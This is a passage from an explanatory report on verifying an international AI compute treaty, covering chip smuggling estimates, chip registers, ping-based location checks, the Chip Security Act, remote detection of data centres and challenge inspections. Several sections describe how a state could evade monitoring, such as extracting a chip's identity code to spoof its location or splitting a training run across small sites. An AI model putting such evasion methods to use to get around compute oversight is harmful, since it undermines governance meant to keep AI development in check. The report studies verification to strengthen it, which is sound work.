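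If Nvidia's later count is right, the documented total falls by more than a third. Epoch AI had allowed for this by including zero in its range for Megaspeed. As at Tokai, a large gap went unexplained for a long time, and the explanation then came from an interested party. An independent inspector with Nvidia's sales ledger could have checked the chips by serial number, which is impossible with plutonium dust.

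Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is about 70 times the compute that the largest run in Shavit's table would need, though the chips went to many buyers. Yet 3% of the stock is far too small to detect by comparing estimated sales with estimated holdings, because the sales estimates alone may be off by half. Investigators found the known cases through indictments, informants and paperwork.

Some of that paperwork contains mismatches like the shipper/receiver differences at reprocessing plants. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This mismatch is worth investigating but doesn't prove smuggling, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.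 Importing countries tend to record where goods were made, while exporting countries tend to record where they were sent. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined trade data with Chinese government records and company ownership records to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities.

Electricity capacity offers another check on where chips have gone. In a criminal case that US prosecutors brought in March 2026, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald notes that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. An inspector could have seen that the declared destination was doubtful without visiting the country.

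### Registers and location checks

A chip register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and the owner would have to report every sale or move. In Scher and Thiergart's description, inspectors first establish where the chips are, through visits or by following them from the factory, and then use cameras or the chips' own security features to make sure they stay there. This is continuity of knowledge applied to computers, and inspectors who lost it would have to count the chips again.

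CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands several times. Otherwise, a chip could go untracked after a resale because each owner thought the next one was reporting it.

CSET considers "ping-based" location checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, the most robust and feasible way to test such a register. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how the checks work. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times its reply, which includes a code proving the chip's identity. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip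 is no more than 1,500 km away. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is nearer 1,000 km.

A fast reply shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may mean that the chip is far away or the network is congested. A chip that never replies may be stolen, broken or switched off. Regulators would have to decide how slow a reply, or how long a silence, justifies a visit. Shorter limits would catch more missing chips but also cause more unnecessary visits. The method reveals a chip's approximate distance but not its address, which makes it easier for owners to accept.

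Location checks could work well against a smuggler, but their reliability against a government depends on whether the chip can keep its identity code secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the code could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and MIRI's *Summary* of their work adds that current chips were not designed to withstand an attacker with a government's resources. CSET concludes that location checks would give investigators useful leads at a "non-trivial" but feasible cost, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

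### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal to require such checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on exported covered chips. The mechanism should allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Options include location signals and periodic on-site audits.

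Rehman, who writes as an interested reader rather than a lawyer, objects to the word "periodic" in the bill because owners who know when auditors will arrive can move chips before the visit. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as they are in nuclear safeguards. The objection is sound, though the bill's wording would still let the department make surprise visits.

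The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

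In November, senators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill. Nvidia's chief executive testified on export controls at a Senate hearing on 3 December, and afterwards Senator Jim Banks was still urging colleagues to pass the measures, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

Even if it passes, the act would cover only exported chips. A treaty between the United States and China would also have to cover the 72% of compute already in the United States and the chips China makes for itself.

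### Looking from outside

If chips escape the register, inspectors have to look for the places that house them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, review five methods that need no permission from the suspected state:

| Method | What it might reveal | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Construction, cooling equipment, waste heat | The site may resemble other industry |
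| Electricity data | A large load that nobody has explained | Factories and other computing also use a lot |
| Customs records | A surge in chip imports | A country may make its own chips |
| Financial records | Large purchases of specialised hardware | Buyers may act through other companies |
| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff have seen | Few people may know, and they may fear reprisals |

Baker and colleagues count national intelligence agencies as one of their six layers of verification. These agencies could draw on the other five and also intercept communications.

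Wasil and colleagues do not say how small a data centre any of the methods could detect. They write that the methods can "plausibly" detect large-scale AI infrastructure, and caution that coarse electricity measurements may reveal only large violations. By contrast, the test-ban network's planners could state the smallest explosion it would have a 90% chance of detecting in each region.

Published figures show that the systems analysts might need to find vary widely in size. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the power demand of xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, at about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Scher and Thiergart think a treaty might have to monitor a cluster of 5,000 H100s. Nvidia rates each chip at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws about twice as much power as its chips, so this cluster would need about 7 megawatts. A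 run above MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations could use a far smaller system, since in Shavit's table 82 chips complete 2.6 × 10^24 operations in a year. Those chips would fit in a few cabinets, and no analyst could identify them by their heat or electricity use.

The largest systems are becoming easier to detect because their power needs have doubled every year. But chips' computing power per watt has risen by about a third a year. At that rate, a site with the same electricity supply could hold about four times as much computing power after five years, so a detection limit set in megawatts would allow more undetected computing power each year.

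Public researchers have had mixed results in tracking Chinese compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which the group estimated to have 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre. So analysts can estimate the size of a known site even when the country publishes little about it. But economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the total for known Chinese systems as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the data are opaque. Neither case shows how well a government could search, since spy satellites and agents can find things that public researchers cannot.

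### Telling one data centre from another

False alarms may be a bigger problem than missed sites. A large, hot building with a heavy electricity load might be a smelter, a cloud company's data centre or a weather service's supercomputer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power measurements alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false positive rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson counted false alarms from a sensor on a single chip inside the building, which does not supply that rate. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but they used data from inside cooperative data centres, and no one had systematically tested them on disguised work.

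Nuclear inspectors have better clues than inspectors looking for undeclared chips would. Uranium enrichment leaves particles on walls, but chips give off no radiation, and a room looks like any other empty room once they are removed. Seismologists can compare an explosion's P and S waves to tell it from an earthquake. A data centre gives off heat for years, but the heat is the same whether a training run is lawful or not.

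A big site takes many months to build, so analysts who miss it in January can look again in February. This helps a little, but if they missed it because it looked like a warehouse, they will probably make the same mistake again, just as weighing something again on a faulty scale repeats the error.

### Small amounts in many places

Developers are getting better at linking distant data centres to train a single model, and Scher and Thiergart think that a state determined to evade a treaty could spread a training run across many modest sites. According to MIRI's summary, cheats will turn to smaller sites if inspectors watch only the largest ones.

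A country that spreads a training run over many sites may never have one that looks large enough to inspect. This resembles protracted diversion, in which someone removes nuclear material in small amounts over a long period. Just as analysts at a plutonium plant add up the weekly balances, inspectors would have to add up all the chips that one owner or government controls across all sites and apply the threshold to the total. They would need a register to do this, because they can't count chips at sites they don't know about. The minimum size for registration would also have to be low, which would bring in many more universities and small companies that have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

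A cheat who splits a training run across several sites needs staff, power and equipment at each one, and every extra site gives inspectors another chance of discovering the run. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding each of ten sites, the IAEA's lowest grade of detection, and the chances were independent, they would find at least one 89% of the time. Independence is doubtful, because whatever hid one site would probably hide the others. Inspectors would also have to recognise that the site they had found was part of a larger run.

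Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between chips as well as counting the chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions needs to send out only text. An agreement could allow groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to anything outside it. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code, but only at sites they already knew about.

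### Would a hidden site be found?

Wasil and colleagues are fairly hopeful that several detection methods together could cover one another's weaknesses, though they accept that no single method is foolproof. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident, comparing an unapproved training run to a plane trying to leave a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. But that comparison assumes inspectors who work alongside the staff of known laboratories and data centres. It therefore supports checks on correctness, meaning whether declared activity matches what was reported, and doesn't apply to hidden sites, which have no inspectors.

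Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips because they doubt that inspectors could find a covert data centre. Baker and colleagues classify satellite images and open-source information as "less robust" supplements. They give more weight to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, though they say it is unclear how effective these three are.

On the published evidence, the doubters have the better case for anything smaller than the largest data centres. A site on the scale of Colossus would be very hard to hide from a government that was looking for it. For a few thousand chips, the strongest protection is a reliable count of production, because it limits how much compute could be hidden even if no one finds the building. That protection weakens if a state can make advanced chips in a factory that inspectors have never visited, and Ansari warns that the period in which so few factories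 make them is ending.

### Challenge inspections

Someone has to investigate missing chips, an unusual heat source or an anonymous tip in person. In arms control, a challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a place that the state has not declared.

These visits would be more useful if a treaty required states to register all their AI chips. Any unregistered chips that inspectors found would then be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had computed. They could count chips and read serial numbers without seeing any models or code. They would need to arrive quickly, because a state could truck away servers within the 24 hours' notice that is usual under the Additional Protocol, although power lines and cooling equipment would take longer to remove.

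The rules on who can stop an inspection matter as much as the notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the treaty's executive council can block it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 council members would have to approve an inspection before it could begin. No state demanded an inspection under the chemical rule in that treaty's first 25 years, although the rule looks much stronger. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing has made an accusation it can't support and has shown its rival what its intelligence agencies got wrong.

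The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would avoid that embarrassment but bring back the problem of false alarms. A low threshold would send inspectors mostly to lawful data centres, whose owners would fear for their trade secrets, while a high one would rarely send them to a site of a few thousand chips. Negotiators could cap annual visits, as they tried to do in 1963, but they would need to know how many ordinary sites look suspicious to judge whether the cap was high enough.

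A state that has something to hide may also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation and that other parties could presume the worst, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That would give governments grounds to respond, but they still would not know how many chips were inside, just as the IAEA could not say how much plutonium was missing after North Korea's refusal in 1993.
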